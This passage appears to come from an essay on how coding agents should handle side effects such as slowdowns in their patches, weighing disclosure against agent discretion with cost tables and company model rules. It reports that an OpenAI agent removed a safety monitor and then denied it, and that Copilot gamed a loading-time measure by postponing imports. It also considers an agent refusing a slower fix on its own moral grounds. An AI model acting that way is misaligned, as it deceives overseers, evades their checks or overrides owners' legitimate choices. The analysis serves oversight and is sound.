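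Real users would not make this bargain because most don't know about the slowdown, organizing a collection would cost each of them more than the dollar at stake, and anyone can hold back and hope that others will pay. This would probably not have surprised Coase. Medema (2020), in *The Coase Theorem at Sixty*, writes that Coase did not intend to offer a theorem and used negotiated solutions as a convenient fiction to expose the flaws in Pigou's approach. Coase's article is therefore a poor argument for leaving hidden costs to the market, and is more useful as a reason to compare what each realistic arrangement would cost everyone involved.

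That comparison depends heavily on how the harm is spread. If one user runs the library on the 10,000-core service, that user loses $26,280 a year and would gain by writing the faster version and giving it to the maintainer. When the harm is spread thinly across many users, none of them has such a reason to act. If people import Astropy a million times a day and each import takes 0.12 seconds longer, the extra processor time costs about $365 a year. If a person is waiting at one import in ten, the lost time would be worth about $122,000 a year at $100 an hour, but only if it makes sense to add up millions of 0.12-second waits. Someone who gives such short waits no value will reach the opposite conclusion from the same measurements.

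A maintainer can at least tell affected users about the side effect. Astropy's changelog already lists performance improvements, and it could list known slowdowns too. Users who care could then stay on the old version, report how much the slowdown affects them, or offer a fix.

### What AI companies tell their models

Companies that train coding agents publish rules for their models' behavior, some of which cover side effects. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025, revised October 2026) requires an agent and its user to share an understanding of what the agent may do. This "scope of autonomy" covers the goals the agent may pursue, the side effects it may cause, such as spending time or money, and the points at which it must stop and ask. Within that scope, the agent should minimize side effects, prefer easily reversed actions, and avoid lasting unpleasant surprises.

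OpenAI was mainly thinking of the agent's own actions, such as buying tickets, sending emails, deleting files and even generating text, which uses the customer's time and money. A patch that works but runs slowly also fits the general description of a bad surprise, which is a lasting negative result that the user may not have meant to allow, though it isn't one of the examples. The suggested record of an agent's scope has a maximum cost field, which limits the agent's own spending, and a free-text field where an overseer could add a limit on slowdowns.

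In an example from the same version, a user asks an agent to fix a memory leak in an image-processing function, and the agent edits the file directly and explains the change in one sentence. OpenAI approves of this response because the user had switched on automatic edits. The explanation describes the change but not its effect on the function's speed.

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment for situations their instructions don't cover, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reports that the rule on controlling and communicating side effects moved from the root level, which no user can override, to the user level, where users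 can override it explicitly. Mowshowitz regrets the move but passes on an AI model's assessment that it changes little in practice. A requirement to treat side effects as real, even when the task looks like a test, remains at the root level.

The new version also addresses who should decide. As Mowshowitz quotes it, the model should consider how a user might respond to "overlooked consequences" and can point them out, but it should not treat its prediction of the user's eventual decision as one already made. For a slow patch, this suggests telling the overseer about the slowdown instead of silently choosing for them. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, describes a related rule on using context and memories. The model should state its assumption or ask when something is unclear or sensitive, or when an action would be expensive. For example, an agent that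 pays bills automatically should check with the user if the bank details have changed.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) relies more on the standards of a good professional. Anthropic wants its model, Claude, to do careful work even if no one will check it, which applies to side effects that no test measures. It also wants Claude to stay within the scope of the task and to flag a course of action that seems mistaken while respecting the final decision of the person in charge. On long tasks, where waiting for an answer can waste a lot of time, Anthropic suggests that Claude look for ways to keep working, such as making its choices clear and reversible.

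These documents describe how the companies intend their models to behave, and both companies acknowledge that the models don't always behave that way. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that a week before the revision, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. An overseer who relies on agents to report side effects should therefore check some of the reports independently.

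### Should the agent decide or disclose?

One argument for letting agents decide is that most side effects are small. Correct patches for the same bug usually differ in speed by less than 1%. If agents reported every detectable difference, reviewers would read about many slowdowns that don't matter and might stop reading before they reached one that did. OpenAI likewise argues against requiring users to confirm trivial actions, because this could train them to approve every request automatically. Reviewers already have little attention to spare, and many people merge their own agents' performance fixes within an hour.

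An agent that has just read the code, and may have tried several repairs, has information that a reviewer lacks. It is well placed to choose the faster of two otherwise equal repairs, and no one needs to approve that choice because it gives nothing up. Agents also make it cheaper to avoid a slowdown. If an agent can write and test the faster version for $5 of computing, it makes little sense to ask whether the overseer would rather spend $400 of a developer's time.

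The case for disclosure is that the agent usually doesn't know the most important number, which is how many cores the code runs on. The repository seldom shows whether it is one or 10,000, and the conclusion in the example above depends on it. Agents' estimates of speed aren't reliable enough to make up for this, since most of the specific speedups that Qi and colleagues tested were smaller than claimed.

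Even a correct estimate doesn't give the agent authority to overrule the owner, who pays the $26,280 and may have good reasons to accept that expense, such as a plan to retire the service next month. An agent that refused a slower fix because of its emissions would be imposing its own view of a harm that the owner may legally ignore. Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, an agent must not act as an enforcer of morality, but it should prefer approaches that cause little disruption to people other than the user. It could therefore choose the cleaner of two equally good patches and mention the emissions of the other, but it could not overrule the owner.

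Whether a question is worth asking depends on the chance of a serious mistake. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 5% chance that its 1% slowdown will affect the large service and a 95% chance that it will affect only the daily script. The table shows the expected loss in the first year, compared with making the right choice every time. It assumes the overseer takes two minutes to answer a question.

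| What the agent does | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Accepts the slowdown without asking | 5% × ($26,280 − $400) = $1,294 |
| Always has a developer write the faster version | 95% × $400 = $380 |
| Asks the overseer | About $3 |

Asking is by far the cheapest option here, provided the overseer reads the question. If the overseer approves nine out of ten requests without reading them, asking reduces the expected loss only to about $1,170, and always paying for the faster version becomes the better policy. Disclosure therefore helps only to the extent that the overseer reads it, and an agent that asks about everything leaves the overseer less attention for each question.

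An agent can make its reports easier to use by stating the scale at which the slowdown starts to matter. For example, it could write that the fix adds about 1% to the service's processor time, and that a faster version would take four hours to write and would recover the cost of that work within a year if the service runs on more than 150 cores. A reviewer who knows the size of the service can then decide in seconds whether the faster version is worthwhile, without having to estimate the slowdown, and the agent doesn't have to guess how heavily the code is used.

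Disclosure to the overseer does much less for people outside the project. A maintainer who reads that a patch makes the library slower for its users still has no financial reason to act. Similarly, a developer in Weber and colleagues' survey saw no point in saving energy because someone else paid the bills. A budget works better if those users help set it. For example, a project could agree with its largest users that import time won't rise above 0.2 seconds, and the agent would then need approval only for changes that exceed that limit.

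### When a measurement becomes a target

One objection to all of these rules is that anything an overseer measures becomes something for the agent to optimize. The agent may improve the number without improving what the overseer cares about, or improve it by making something unmeasured worse. Both have happened with speed. Copilot cut a module's loading time by postponing imports that every session needed anyway. Caching and buffering often trade memory for speed, and most of the pull requests that use them don't report memory use.

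The objection is a good reason to choose measurements carefully, but not to go back to judging agents on tests alone, because test results are also measurements and leave out more. In Copilot's case, a better measure than loading time would have been the time until the program produced its first result, which postponing an import doesn't shorten.

The pressure a measurement puts on an agent depends on how the overseer uses it. If an agent's reward rises with every millisecond it saves, the agent always has a reason to sacrifice something else for speed. A limit of 0.2 seconds on import time creates no further pressure once the agent has met it, although an agent that can barely meet the limit may sacrifice a lot to do so. A figure that only the reviewer sees creates even less pressure, as long as nobody later uses the reviewer's decisions to train the agent.

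### When checking costs more than the harm

Another objection is that finding a slowdown can cost more than living with it. The main expense is usually people's time. If an engineer needs an hour to choose a workload and read the results, each check costs about $100. Processor time costs much less. Detecting a 1% slowdown amid 3% noise takes 144 runs of each version, but if each run keeps one core busy for ten minutes, they use only 48 core-hours in total and cost $1.44.

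On the 10,000-core service, the $100 check pays for itself within a year if about one patch in 260 causes a 1% slowdown that would otherwise go unnoticed. On a ten-core service, a 1% slowdown costs only $26 a year. The owner wouldn't pay $400 to remove it, so the check can't pay for itself.

The owner of the small service still has a reason to look for large slowdowns. On ten cores, spending $400 to remove a slowdown pays off within a year only if the slowdown is at least about 15%. With 3% noise, three runs of each version would almost certainly reveal a slowdown that large, and an agent could do those runs automatically for every patch.
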